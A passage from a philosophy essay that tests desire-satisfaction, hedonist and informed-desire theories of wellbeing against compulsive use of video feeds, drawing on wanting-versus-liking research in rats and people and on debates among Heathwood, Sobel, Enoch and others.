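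This changes the calculation for the woman with the video app. In the earlier example with invented numbers, watching left her 37 points worse off. Now suppose she watches with gusto, is purely averse to exhaustion and purely attracted to the morning run, and hates the twenty restless minutes without her phone.

| What affects her | If she watches | If she leaves the phone in the kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|
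| Clips, or restlessness without them | +27 | −6 |
| Exhaustion the next day | −20 | 0 |
| The run with her friend | 0 | +15 |
| Total | +7 | +9 |

Watching now leaves her only two points worse off, because the missed run is no longer a harm and feeling rested is no longer a benefit in itself. If she would also hate to let her friend down, the difference grows again. But a theorist who accepts Pallies's view can't rely as heavily on the opportunity-cost reply when people scroll with gusto. If she scrolls without enthusiasm, the clips add nothing, and watching leaves her at −20, 29 points below where she would be without the phone.

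People can also open a feed to get away from something unpleasant. In *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, Ayars describes two reasons you might cross a room at a party to talk to a stranger. You might be drawn to the person, or you might be afraid of seeming antisocial. Your behavior would look the same in both cases. Similarly, one person may open an app because she is looking forward to a friend's photographs, and another because he is bored or afraid of missing what everyone will talk about tomorrow.

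Ayars thinks a life run entirely on the second kind of motive would lack something important. Her example is a professor who teaches only to avoid being fired, grades papers only to avoid her students' anger and does research only because she fears being insignificant. Even if she avoids all of this, her life seems gray. Pallies can explain this by saying that she escapes many evils but gains no goods. Ayars thinks this explanation is incomplete, because being drawn toward something can be good for a person before she gets it, and even if she never does. A student pianist may benefit from hours of tedious practice because he is working toward something that appeals to him. Someone who scrolls only to escape boredom doesn't get this benefit, even if the boredom goes away.

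Engagement metrics record both motives as attraction to the feed. Better logging wouldn't distinguish them, because the difference disappears when desire is defined by behavior. As Heathwood explains in his later paper, being disposed to make something stop is the same as being disposed to bring about its absence, so a behavioral aversion to boredom is a behavioral desire not to be bored. Muting and reporting, which X's formula penalizes, can show an aversion to a post, but not to whatever the user opened the app to escape.

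The price people put on an app doesn't show their motive for using it either. Pallies imagines a spirit who offers clear skies for a fee. You might pay more because you delight at the thought of sunshine or because you dread clouds. When college students named a price for leaving TikTok while others stayed, much of it seems to have reflected a fear of missing out. On Pallies's view, using TikTok for that reason protected them from something bad without doing them any positive good. This doesn't settle what each visit was like, since someone can open an app out of fear and then find something delightful on it.

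Escaping something may do more good than Pallies allows. Fanciullo, in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, compares a day of staring at a wall without emotion to a day of nothing but relief, such as from catching a flight or learning that a deadline has moved. The day of relief seems better. If so, a few clips that relieve someone's boredom at a bus stop may be good for her even if she was never drawn to them. Ayars agrees that relief is pleasant, but denies that any number of such moments would make the professor's life less grim.

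A desire theorist might say that the person at the bus stop wants relief and gets it. Fanciullo thinks this leads to a regress. If her relief is good only because she wants it, then noticing that she has it should give her further joy, which would be good only if she wanted that too, and so on. Heathwood's view of pleasure suggests a way out. He holds that a person who is genuinely attracted to something, and believes that it is happening, thereby takes pleasure in it. Enjoying relief would then mean being attracted to it while having it, with no extra joy to account for. But this works only if a person who is genuinely attracted to what she is getting must take pleasure in it.

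## Wanting and liking

Experiments on rats give some reason to doubt that attraction and pleasure always go together. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, came to think that dopamine makes animals and people want these things but does not increase their enjoyment. If they are right, a person or animal can be strongly attracted to something and get little or no pleasure from it.

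### Sugar in the mouths of rats

Rats can't report whether they enjoy sugar, but their faces give some indication. They lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and human infants react similarly. Berridge used these reactions to measure liking. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that he expected drugs that block dopamine to weaken the rats' reactions to sweetness, but the drugs had no effect on them.

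His team then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine connections. Some rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions deep in the brain, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never chose to eat, drink or seek any other reward. Yet when the researchers ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. The licking doesn't seem to have been a fixed reflex, because the rats began to gape at the same taste after the researchers trained them to dislike it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their reactions to sweetness.

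Raising dopamine in rats increased wanting but did not change liking. The rats pursued and ate more food, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of it. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, rats with raised dopamine also run more eagerly toward sweet rewards and work harder for food.

In later experiments, researchers made rats want something unpleasant. After one or two mildly painful shocks from a rod, rats normally avoid it. The researchers paired these encounters with stimulation of the amygdala, a region that can activate the brain's wanting circuits. The rats then touched the rod repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant. Rats that received the same stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while those that received it with cocaine did the reverse.

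In 1993, Robinson and Berridge published a theory of addiction based on the early findings. They argued that in some people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, and that this change can last for years. The sight of a syringe may then set off an intense craving in someone who enjoys the drug no more than before and may not even expect to enjoy it much. This doesn't happen to everyone, and only about 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

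Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means this pull, which cues can trigger and which a person may not be aware of. He distinguishes it from cognitive desire, the more ordinary kind of wanting, in which someone has a goal in mind. The two usually work together, but a recovering alcoholic can sincerely want to stay sober and still feel a pull to drink.

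### Milkshakes and placebo buttons

In people, disease and medication can alter dopamine, though less drastically than the experiments did in rats. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, but Robinson and Berridge report that patients rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes normally, even when they have become apathetic about such things. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Other patients crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

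A ten-year study of drinkers found a similar separation between wanting and liking without any medication. Those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They believed both buttons gave them a placebo and often insisted they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

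These findings may not apply to everyday life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review that treats wanting and liking as normally connected, points out that cases where they separate often involve artificial interference with dopamine. Addictive drugs interfere with it directly, unlike apps. Robinson and Berridge designed their theory for drugs, but they now think that some people's compulsive gambling or eating involves a similar process, since brain scans show strong reactions to the relevant cues. They also mention that rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time. This fits feeds rather well, since people who swipe to the next clip don't know whether it will be any good.

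### Checking more than enjoying

Niklas Ihssen and Michael Wadsley, psychologists at Durham University, have looked for the same separation in social media users. In preliminary research, they found that people who reported stronger urges to use social media checked it more often and showed more signs of problematic use. They then surveyed 411 people aged 18 to 30 for *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (2022). Four statements measured liking, such as that using social media gave the person pleasure, and four measured wanting, such as that seeing their phone gave them a strong desire to check. Participants also reported how long they spent on social media, how often they checked it, and which of nine signs of addiction they had.

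The table shows what share of the differences between people liking accounted for, and how much more wanting added.

| Outcome | Liking alone | Added by wanting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours a day | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| How often they checked | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Signs of addiction | 5.4% | 12.4% |

People with stronger urges to use social media checked it more often than others who enjoyed it just as much. But when the analysis included both wanting and liking, liking was the slightly better predictor of hours spent. This makes some sense, since an urge may be enough to make someone open an app, while enjoyment helps keep them there. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, a survey of why people use these sites, also found that hours and checking were associated with distinct motives. On this evidence, frequent checking is a better sign of compulsion than long sessions, which critics of feeds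 often treat as the clearest sign.

In the survey, people with stronger urges to use social media also tended to enjoy it more (the correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The results therefore don't show that people want social media without liking it. Wanting and liking together accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in checking. Because the researchers questioned everybody only once, they couldn't tell whether urges lead to checking or the reverse.

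Wadsley and Ihssen also tried to measure wanting without asking about it. Participants pressed keys that made a picture of a phone seem to move toward or away from them. They took an average of 666 milliseconds to bring a social media logo closer, compared with 784 for the logo of an app such as Maps or Weather. The bias was no stronger in people with more signs of addiction, and it accounted for less than 2% of the differences in checking. Being drawn to the logos seems common among young adults, most of whom don't have a serious problem.

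File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, asked about wanting less directly, because people who are struggling to give something up may deny wanting it. They asked 749 people to imagine that they were about to do something they had been doing too much, and to estimate how much willpower they would need to resist and, separately, how good it would feel. The survey covered fourteen substances and activities, from alcohol to social media. People who did a thing more intensively thought they would need more willpower, but expected to feel very slightly less good before and during it. This is closer to the pattern in the addiction research, though the figures combine all fourteen habits, so social media alone might look different.

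Willpower is an imperfect measure of what drove the rats. Someone may need a lot of it to resist something because she craves it, or because she is bored. Berridge doubts that people can observe the underlying process well in themselves. He describes an experiment in which researchers showed thirsty people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, after the happy faces than after the angry ones. Their ratings of their own mood hadn't changed, and they could not have named the faces as a reason for wanting the drink.

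Some checking may not involve wanting at all. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie told a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He was so used to lighting a cigarette after food that he had lit one after finishing the apple without noticing. People sometimes open an app in much the same way. A survey about urges will probably miss these cases, or record them as wanting when people try to explain them afterward.

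Surveys can therefore show that people's reported urges and reported enjoyment are distinct and predict different habits. They can't show that an overreacting dopamine system causes anyone's scrolling, or how many sessions consist of clips people wanted but didn't like.

### A loaf full of cheese

Philosophers need only one such clip. Suppose a video opens with a baker about to cut into an enormous loaf. The woman with the video app badly wants to see what is inside, and the prospect really appeals to her. When the baker cuts the loaf open and it is full of cheese, the woman feels nothing much and swipes to the next video.

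If seeing the cheese did her no good, the simple desire-satisfaction theory is false, because she wanted to see inside the loaf and she did. Discounting behavioral desires that come without enthusiasm doesn't help, since she was enthusiastic until the loaf was cut.

A hedonist can easily explain this case. If only liking counts, the woman may have gained a second or two of pleasant suspense, but she gained nothing from the cheese. Hedonism also explains the gap between engagement and wellbeing, because a feed can give people more things to want without giving them more to enjoy. But a hedonist has to deny that getting what you want is ever good for you apart from the pleasure. On this view, the football fan who is asleep when her team wins gets no benefit unless she enjoys hearing about it later.

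Someone who thinks that the sleeping fan benefits could insist that getting what you want is good for you even if you don't like it. Then seeing the cheese was good for the woman, if only slightly. That may be tolerable in her case, but it is much harder to accept for the cocaine users. They felt nothing from the drug, didn't know they had received any, and gave up nothing else they wanted by pressing the button. On this view, each dose still benefited them slightly, if their disposition to press counts as a desire.

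The difference between cue-triggered wanting and cognitive desire suggests a compromise. A desire theorist could count cognitive desires whether or not satisfying them brings pleasure, and count cue-triggered wanting only when it does. The fan's hope that her team will win would then count even while she sleeps, but the users' pull toward the cocaine button would not. These answers are sensible, but Berridge drew the distinction to explain behavior, and a difference in how two desires arise doesn't by itself make one matter more. A calmly formed plan to count blades of grass, for example, doesn't obviously matter more than a sudden wish for bread prompted by the smell of a bakery.

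### Pleasure as attraction to what one has

On Heathwood's view of pleasure, liking and desire are much more closely connected than these responses assume. He considers desire more basic, so liking is one kind of attraction, directed at what a person believes they have.

In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) defends the same account of pleasure. He quotes Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach, who write that a sensation is never pleasant on its own and that the brain has to add a "hedonic gloss" to it. Fanciullo suggests that genuine desire provides the gloss.

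On this account, the woman enjoyed nothing because the contents of the loaf no longer appealed to her when she saw them. If they had still appealed to her, she would have liked seeing them. Melinda Vadas, a philosopher whom Heathwood quotes, describes desires of this kind as partly predictions of how one will feel, and the woman's prediction was wrong.

That explains why she felt no pleasure, but it doesn't settle whether she benefited. A theorist could count an attraction only if it lasts until the thing arrives, and conclude that she didn't. Heathwood is inclined to count desires about later times too, which suggests that she did, because a moment earlier she was attracted to seeing inside the loaf. He could reply that she was attracted to a surprise worth seeing, and didn't get one. That is plausible for the loaf, but people sometimes get exactly what they were looking forward to and find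 that they no longer care about it. He would then have to decide whether the earlier attraction counts.

The table shows whether each view implies a benefit.

| Case | Every satisfied want counts | Attraction counts if it lasts until the thing arrives | Only liking counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees inside the loaf and is delighted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She sees inside the loaf and finds it flat | Yes | No | No |
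| Cocaine users get a dose they can't feel | Yes | No | No |
| The fan's team wins while she is asleep | Yes | Yes | No |

The view in the middle column gives the answers many people would want, since the fan presumably doesn't stop caring about her team when she falls asleep. But it relies on attraction being the same attitude before a person gets a thing and while she has it, and the experiments suggest that these may be two separate states.

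The rats without dopamine liked sugar but did nothing to get it. If their liking was a form of attraction, an animal can be attracted to something without any tendency to pursue it. Heathwood doesn't take a position on whether this is possible, and notes that most philosophers seem to assume it isn't. He can accept the possibility fairly easily, because only appeal matters on his theory, whatever effort someone makes. But he would then have to explain what the rats' response to sugar has in common with the enthusiasm of someone waiting for a baker to cut a loaf, other than that both can be called attraction.

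The rats that kept returning to the shock rod raise the opposite problem, since they had what they wanted and didn't like it. Heathwood could say that the rod drew them without appealing to them, as radios draw the man who feels he has to turn them on. It is harder to be sure about people, such as the Parkinson's patients who crave their medication even more just after taking it. Perhaps the next dose appeals to them rather than the one they have just had. That would fit Heathwood's account, and it also describes someone who spends each clip wanting to see the next.

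A critic may suspect that these replies could explain away any disappointment. Heathwood even suggests that the connection with pleasure can help identify which desires are genuine attractions. His claim is best taken as a proposal about what pleasure is. It has to be judged by how well it makes sense of particular cases, and brain research can't confirm or refute it directly.

Fred Feldman has offered some difficult cases for attraction-based theories. In one, a man who is trying to give up smoking lights a cigarette. He wants to smoke and knows that he is smoking, but he is ashamed and takes no pleasure in it. Fanciullo replies that the man is attracted to smoking but even more averse to it, so his displeasure is greater than his pleasure. The same could be true of someone who is ashamed to be on her phone at midnight. In another case, a gloomy student who believes she is getting very little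 of what she wants takes a drug that lifts her mood. She seems happier, although neither her desires nor her belief about how well they are being satisfied has changed. A defender could answer that she has gained one thing that appeals to her, the way she now feels.

### What feels yummy to imagine

Some people would identify a person's values only by how the person feels when imagining things. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2025) proposes that our values are roughly whatever gives us a feeling of "yumminess" when we imagine it. By this he means a yearning for the thing and a sense that we would be more complete with it. His examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. He distinguishes values from goodness, which he regards as whatever other people tell us we should value.

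The feeling is only a way of finding out what someone values. Wentworth says the values themselves are, loosely speaking, the things in the world that trigger the feeling. His proposal becomes an attraction-based theory of wellbeing if we add that getting these things is good for the person.

Research on wanting makes the yummy feeling hard to interpret. According to Robinson and Berridge, vividly imagining a drug can trigger wanting, just as seeing it can. So when something feels yummy to imagine, the feeling might reflect how much the person would like it, or only how strongly she wants it. When File and colleagues asked people to imagine a single scene, the answers about how good it would feel differed from the answers about how hard it would be to resist.

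Wentworth allows that people sometimes discover in hindsight that they valued something much less than they thought, and he warns against acting on whatever feels yummy at the moment. The woman could say that she valued the loaf less than she thought. But if later experience can show that a yummy feeling was misleading, something other than that feeling must determine whether the thing is valuable to her, and liking is the obvious candidate.

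A commenter on the post objected that Wentworth's account treats a heroin addict's craving like any deep love. The addict finds heroin yummier to imagine than anything else, including the things he used to yearn for. The account therefore implies that he values heroin, perhaps above everything else. The commenter compared him with one of Wentworth's own examples, a gay man in a society that condemns gay relationships. Both men yearn for something that the people around them disapprove of, and the account gives no way to distinguish them. The commenter thought the difference lies in what each man wants to want.

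In a reply to someone else, Wentworth accepts much of this. He says that heroin can overwrite a person's values, and that this is a reason to avoid it beforehand, but that afterward the person has no particular reason, from his own point of view, to change back. This is consistent, but it seems to describe few real addicts. Many sincerely want to quit, so their old values can't have disappeared completely.

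Wentworth can give a better answer by distinguishing wanting from liking. The addict may have come to want the drug far more than he likes it, whereas the gay man may well find a relationship as good as he hoped. But this answer doesn't cover every case. The drinkers in the ten-year study liked alcohol as much as they ever had, and some people probably enjoy heroin more than anything else in their lives. If liking is all that matters, then, leaving aside the damage, the drug does them as much good while the pleasure lasts as love does for someone who enjoys it equally.

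### Hard work and unwelcome truths

Liking alone also leaves out many things that people value but don't enjoy. Another commenter on Wentworth's post values helping sick friends, but is mostly annoyed at the thought of buying a friend's groceries and leaving them at the door. This is a good objection to measuring what someone values by yumminess. It is less of a problem for a hedonist about wellbeing, who can say that the errand is worth doing because it is good for the friend.

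This is harder to say about someone who works for years at something for herself. Suppose a woman spends her evenings for three years learning Welsh so that she can read her late grandmother's letters. The grammar bores her. When she can read the letters, she learns that her grandmother was unhappy for most of her marriage. She would have had more fun watching baking videos. Still, she thinks her life is better for having read the letters, and she would do it again.

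A hedonist might reply that she enjoys *knowing* what her grandmother wrote, even though she doesn't enjoy what she has learned. That may be true, but suppose the satisfaction is faint and brief, while the sadness lasts for years. The hedonist then has to say that the letters made her life worse, at least if they bring her no other pleasure later.

Fanciullo discusses a case from Shelly Kagan that supports the same conclusion. A businessman believes that his family loves him and that his company is doing well. In fact his partner is unfaithful, his family is pretending to love him for his money, and the company is about to collapse. He is exactly as happy as he would be if his beliefs were true, yet many people think he is worse off. Fanciullo considers a version of hedonism that can account for this judgment, on which a pleasure does a person more good when the thing she enjoys has more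 worth. On this view, the businessman's pleasures have less value. The view makes little difference for the woman with the letters, because she has hardly any pleasure whose value the worth of the truth could increase.

Heathwood's theory gives a somewhat more favorable result in her case. Knowing what was in the letters appealed to her throughout those three years, and it may still appeal to her now that she knows. But the size of the benefit depends on how much the knowledge appeals to her, and it may appeal to her less than another clip on a bad evening.

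## Informed desire

On a bad evening, the woman who learned Welsh may find another baking video more appealing than her grandmother's letters. She might feel differently if she vividly pictured both before choosing. According to the informed-desire theory, what is good for a person is getting what she would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. Heathwood specifies that these are non-evaluative facts, such as how long she will watch and how tired she will feel. If they included facts about what is good for her, the theory would be circular.

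The theory grew partly out of a test that John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, states it roughly as follows: if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her wellbeing. A test like this seems needed for feeds, because people often start a clip after seeing only its first second, though many know very well how their evenings on an app tend to go and watch anyway.

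### What it takes to be informed

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, noticed that the things people want most can turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating", a phrase that Heathwood quotes. Sidgwick concluded that if a person's good depends on desire, it must depend on what she would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. To work out her good on the whole, she would also have to foresee all the consequences of everything else she could do. (Sidgwick did not accept the theory in the end.)

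The woman with the video app has no such forecast at ten o'clock. If she did, she would probably want to watch a few of the best clips and then sleep. But Sidgwick considers only what a person could get by choosing it. If she can't stop after a few clips, her only options are ninety minutes or none, and she might well prefer none.

In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test, which asks whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly brought the available facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy". On his view, a desire is rational if it would survive the process and not if it would fade. A desire might fade because it depends on a false belief, for example, or on one atypical experience. Nobody gives the person advice or tells her what is worth wanting.

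This requires much more than knowing the facts. Smokers know that cigarettes cause cancer, but few of them picture a tumor each time they light one. The woman would have to picture the flat clips, the clock and the next morning whenever she reached for her phone, perhaps for weeks. On a theory that counts only rational desires, satisfying the pull toward the next clip would do her good if the pull survived this process, but not if it faded.

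Railton imagines a version of the woman who is fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, makes no errors of reasoning, and always takes the best means to her ends. On his account, the woman's good is what this ideal advisor, considering the actual woman's situation instead of her own, would want the actual woman to want or pursue. Loeb (1995) treats Brandt's and Railton's theories as alternative ways of developing the intuitions that make full information attractive.

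Railton's change avoids a problem that Heathwood illustrates with an example from James Griffin. If Griffin knew what caviar tastes like to people who love it, he might want some. But he has not acquired the taste, so giving him caviar now would not benefit him. An ideal advisor can take this into account and want something else for him. Similarly, a fully informed version of the tired woman might love a difficult documentary but see that the actual woman would get nothing from it at ten at night.

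One problem with appealing to an ideal advisor, Heathwood points out, is that she might despise her ignorant actual self and wish her ill. A theorist could require the advisor to be benevolent, but a benevolent advisor wants what is good for the person she advises, and what is good for a person is what the theory has to explain.

### When she already knows

Suppose the woman has spent hundreds of evenings this way. At ten o'clock she could accurately predict when she will stop, how many clips she will enjoy and how much she will regret the rest. Many people who set time limits on their apps presumably make similar predictions. Telling her the facts would probably change nothing, because she already knows them.

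Heathwood describes a man who needs to have a tooth drilled and knows that going to the dentist is in his long-term interest, but still doesn't want to go. It might help him to feel now how much the tooth will hurt in a month, which is why Sidgwick's forecast has to be emotional. Similarly, the woman knows at eleven o'clock that she will be tired tomorrow, but that knowledge is less vivid than the clip in front of her.

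People sometimes learn things from experience that they couldn't learn from a description. After four weeks without Facebook, people valued it less than before, perhaps because they had found out what their evenings were like without it. But a month away also weakens a habit, so the drop may reflect a change in what they wanted as well as in what they knew.

It is hard to say whether vivid knowledge would remove the pull. It could even strengthen the pull, because the woman would have to picture the funny clips as well as the flat ones, and vividly imagining a reward can trigger wanting, as Robinson and Berridge found with drugs. Some wanting also seems not to depend on what a person expects to enjoy, so it could survive any amount of accurate information about enjoyment. If the woman's pull survived, Brandt's test would count it as rational, and a theorist who relies on that test would have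 no grounds for dismissing it.

On Railton's theory, the pull need not count even if the advisor feels it too. She could still want the actual woman to leave the phone in the kitchen, as a drinker may hope that his brother stays sober. The advisor also always takes the means to her ends, so if the woman's main aim for the evening is to be rested, the advisor won't lose sight of that at eleven. But this instrumental rationality doesn't determine how much the woman should care about sleep compared with clips. If she cares more about the clips, the advisor might tell her to keep watching.

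Heathwood sees no reason why full and vivid information must stop everyone from wanting to count blades of grass, though people easily assume that an informed person would have better taste. He reports a suspicion that philosophers who expect information to have this effect are unconsciously counting the loss of desires for things that aren't worth having as part of becoming informed. Someone who feels sure that a fully informed person would put down the phone and read a novel may be making the same mistake.

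Full information would also destroy some good desires. A fully informed viewer knows that the baker's loaf contains cheese, so she isn't curious about it. If only a person's fully informed desires counted, neither a surprise nor the ending of a detective story could be good for anyone. Railton's advisor can avoid this result by wanting the actual viewer to be surprised, but to want this she has to know what it is like to lack the information she has.

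### Comparing evenings and comparing lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that nobody could have all the knowledge such an advisor needs. Reading about a life doesn't fully show what it is like to live it, so suppose that the advisor lives every life open to the woman, one after another, and remembers them all. Her memories would then change how she experiences the later lives. After many kisses, for example, she can't find out what a kiss would be like for someone who has never kissed anybody.

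Erasing her memory before each new life would avoid this problem, but she would need all the memories back at the end to compare the lives. Sobel doubts that the resulting person would have a single viewpoint from which to rank them. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel writes that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, challenges the common view that people could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. What someone learns from an experience depends partly on her character. A shy person and an outgoing one can go to the same party and learn very different things about what parties are like. An advisor can't be both shy and outgoing at once, so she will know at least one of their lives only from the outside.

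Suppose a man has watched short videos every day since childhood and can't get through a novel. If he had grown up without a phone, he would read for hours and find the videos tiresome. His advisor would have to know how it feels to be absorbed by the videos and bored by novels, and how it feels to have the opposite reactions. But the advisor could know all of this and still not know which reaction to trust.

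Rosati also questions the advisor's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The man could ask why the preferences of such a different being should determine what is good for him. She also objects that the theory identifies people with their current motivations, which may conflict with their ideal of the kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are themselves among a person's motivations. If the man wishes he were a reader, a good advisor will consider that wish along with his fondness for videos. This reply is reasonable, but it does not help someone who has never thought about what kind of person to be.

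These objections matter much less for a single evening. The woman has had many evenings with the app and many without it, and choosing one or the other doesn't turn her into a different person. Her memories of both may be enough to make her desire informed. A defender could accept that informed desire settles small comparisons like this and often leaves large ones open. But parents may wonder whether a child would be better off growing up without feeds, which is a large comparison that the theory may not be able to settle.

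### Getting by with actual desires

A desire theorist might not need to bring in hypothetical people if ill-informed desires were the only reason to do so. The thirsty man wouldn't want to drink from the polluted river if he knew about the pollution, but Heathwood can already explain that the drink leaves him worse off because it frustrates so many of his other actual desires.

This explanation has the advantage of not depending on a guess about psychology. Heathwood also imagines that he craves a slice of cherry pie but has unknowingly developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he learned of the allergy, he might still crave the pie, and eating it would be just as bad for him. Likewise, knowing how her evening will go doesn't make watching any better for the woman. In the earlier example with invented numbers, watching left her 37 points worse off because she wanted sleep and a morning run.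 That total would be the same whether or not information could remove the pull.

Actual desires can also explain some benefits that a person doesn't yet want. In Sobel's example, someone has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. Once she takes a bite, she actually wants the taste she is having, and this desire can explain why the pineapple is good for her. An informed-desire theorist says instead that it is good for her because she would want it if she knew what it was like, but it is hard to see what this hypothetical desire adds. On the actual-desire view, information helps a person choose what will satisfy her, but her actual desires determine what is good for her.

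Cases where the truth never comes out are harder. Suppose a man spends his evenings watching strangers rescue injured dogs, and never learns that the people who made the videos had injured the dogs. If he knew, he would be horrified. A theorist who counts only actual desires can say that he wanted to see dogs being saved and never saw that. Donald Hubin similarly argues that disappointment is a sign that a person never wanted the thing for its own sake. This approach works if the man's desire was specific enough. If he only wanted to watch the next video, that desire was satisfied, and only an appeal to informed desire gives a reason to discount it.

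Heathwood's reply also doesn't cover sessions in which the woman gives up nothing else she wants. His later restriction to genuine attraction can discount scrolling that doesn't appeal to her, but it is a further change to the theory and needs its own defense.

### Cleaning a watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies replacing the desires people have with the ones they would have under better conditions. He compares this with maintaining a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If his watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and he would have no such reason to improve it.

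The same reasoning applies to desires. If something else determines what is good for the woman, informing her could make her desires better evidence of it. But her attraction would then only indicate what is good, as the watch indicates the time, and would no longer make anything good. If her desires do determine what is good for her, there is no independent truth for informed desires to track. The theorist seems to have chosen informed desires only because actual desires give the wrong answers. Enoch objects that many theories could be built to give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favor.

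A philosopher who holds that attraction makes things good has to address this dilemma, but a company that wants to improve its feed doesn't. The company could ask well-informed users what they want to see and treat their answers as evidence of what is good, whatever makes it good.

In 1994 Sobel called the full-information approach unworkable, but in his 2009 paper he defends its motive. He thinks the motive is simply that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. He points out that anyone trying to rig a theory to give the right answers would hardly choose one whose answers are so hard to work out.

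His main example is ice cream tasting. To find out which flavor someone likes best, testers might have her cleanse her palate between samples, and they might vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They don't need a prior view about which flavor she should prefer. The facts they are trying to make clear to her are about how each flavor tastes.

For example, a woman scrolling through a feed taps on a misleading thumbnail for a rye bread recipe and gets an advertisement for a mattress. The platform records a click, but few people would say that she got what she wanted. We can see the mistake without a theory of objective value or evidence about anyone's wellbeing.

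Sobel's motive fits some ordinary practices. People ask locals which restaurants are good, and Sobel remarks that it would be weird not to ask for fear that the resulting desires might seem alien. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. In both cases, people treat an ill-informed want as a poor guide to what someone is after.

Enoch answers the appeal to practice by arguing that most people implicitly believe some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes, and seek information because they think it helps them find out which. The practice would then support gathering information as a way of learning what is good, but not the theory that informed desires make things good. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat philosophers who propose to *revise* ordinary ideas about value instead of describing them. Sobel notes that many defenders of informed desire,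 including Railton and Brandt, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, explains the practice of idealizing desires without appealing to independent values. People who act on every immediate want get into trouble by their own standards, such as ill health, broken marriages and garish wallpaper. They learn to stop, gather information and think about their later desires, because choices based on poor acquaintance with the options don't satisfy them for long. This is probably the most convincing answer to the charge that idealizing is an arbitrary fix. But it may support Heathwood's view at least as well. If people should inform themselves because ill-informed choices frustrate their other desires, the harm could consist entirely in frustrating those actual desires.

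Enoch also thinks that anyone who starts from the resonance constraint should count every actual desire, because the constraint concerns what can engage a person as she is, not an improved version of her. Sobel replies that this would include desires the person finds alien, while people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. At midnight, the woman may feel that the pull toward the next clip is hardly hers. She is unlikely to feel that way about what she would have wanted at ten o'clock if she had known better how the evening would go. If Sobel is right, the resonance constraint gives no special support to counting every actual desire, the version of the theory closest to ranking by engagement.

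Enoch was not persuaded, and replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel's reason for idealizing is sound, it applies only to desires that rest on mistakes. The woman who can accurately predict her evening wants the next clip as it really is, including its dull stretches. Her desire is not uninformed, so an advisor who overrules it must have some other reason.

### Which restrictions have reasons of their own

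Enoch's question applies to any theory on which some desires count and others don't. Hubin, for instance, has to explain why only desires for things for their own sake count. Defenders who move from engagement to a better kind of attraction likewise have to explain why only that kind counts. If they adopted the restriction only because people seem to gain little from their feeds, a critic could fairly accuse them of changing the theory to escape the evidence.

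Philosophers proposed versions of all four main restrictions long before anyone ranked posts by engagement, so none was devised to handle the gap between engagement and wellbeing. But a restriction can still be ad hoc if its only purpose was to escape an older counterexample. Parfit's proposal to count only global desires looks ad hoc in this way, because he introduced it to deal with the case of a man who takes a harmless addictive drug every morning.

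Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction has the strongest independent support. It fits the wording of the resonance constraint and helps explain self-sacrifice, and neither reason depends on the example of feeds.

Hedonists have an independent reason to count only liking, because they never thought that wanting made anything good. Desire theorists who require an attraction to last until its object arrives have a less secure independent reason for doing so. Heathwood's 2005 paper builds this requirement into the meaning of satisfaction. On his account, if someone wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer cares, his desire was never satisfied. This is plausible, but Heathwood also uses the requirement to explain why a gadget from a late-night infomercial does its buyer no good if he has stopped wanting it by the time it arrives. The requirement is therefore partly a way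 to protect the theory from counterexamples, though a fairly natural one.

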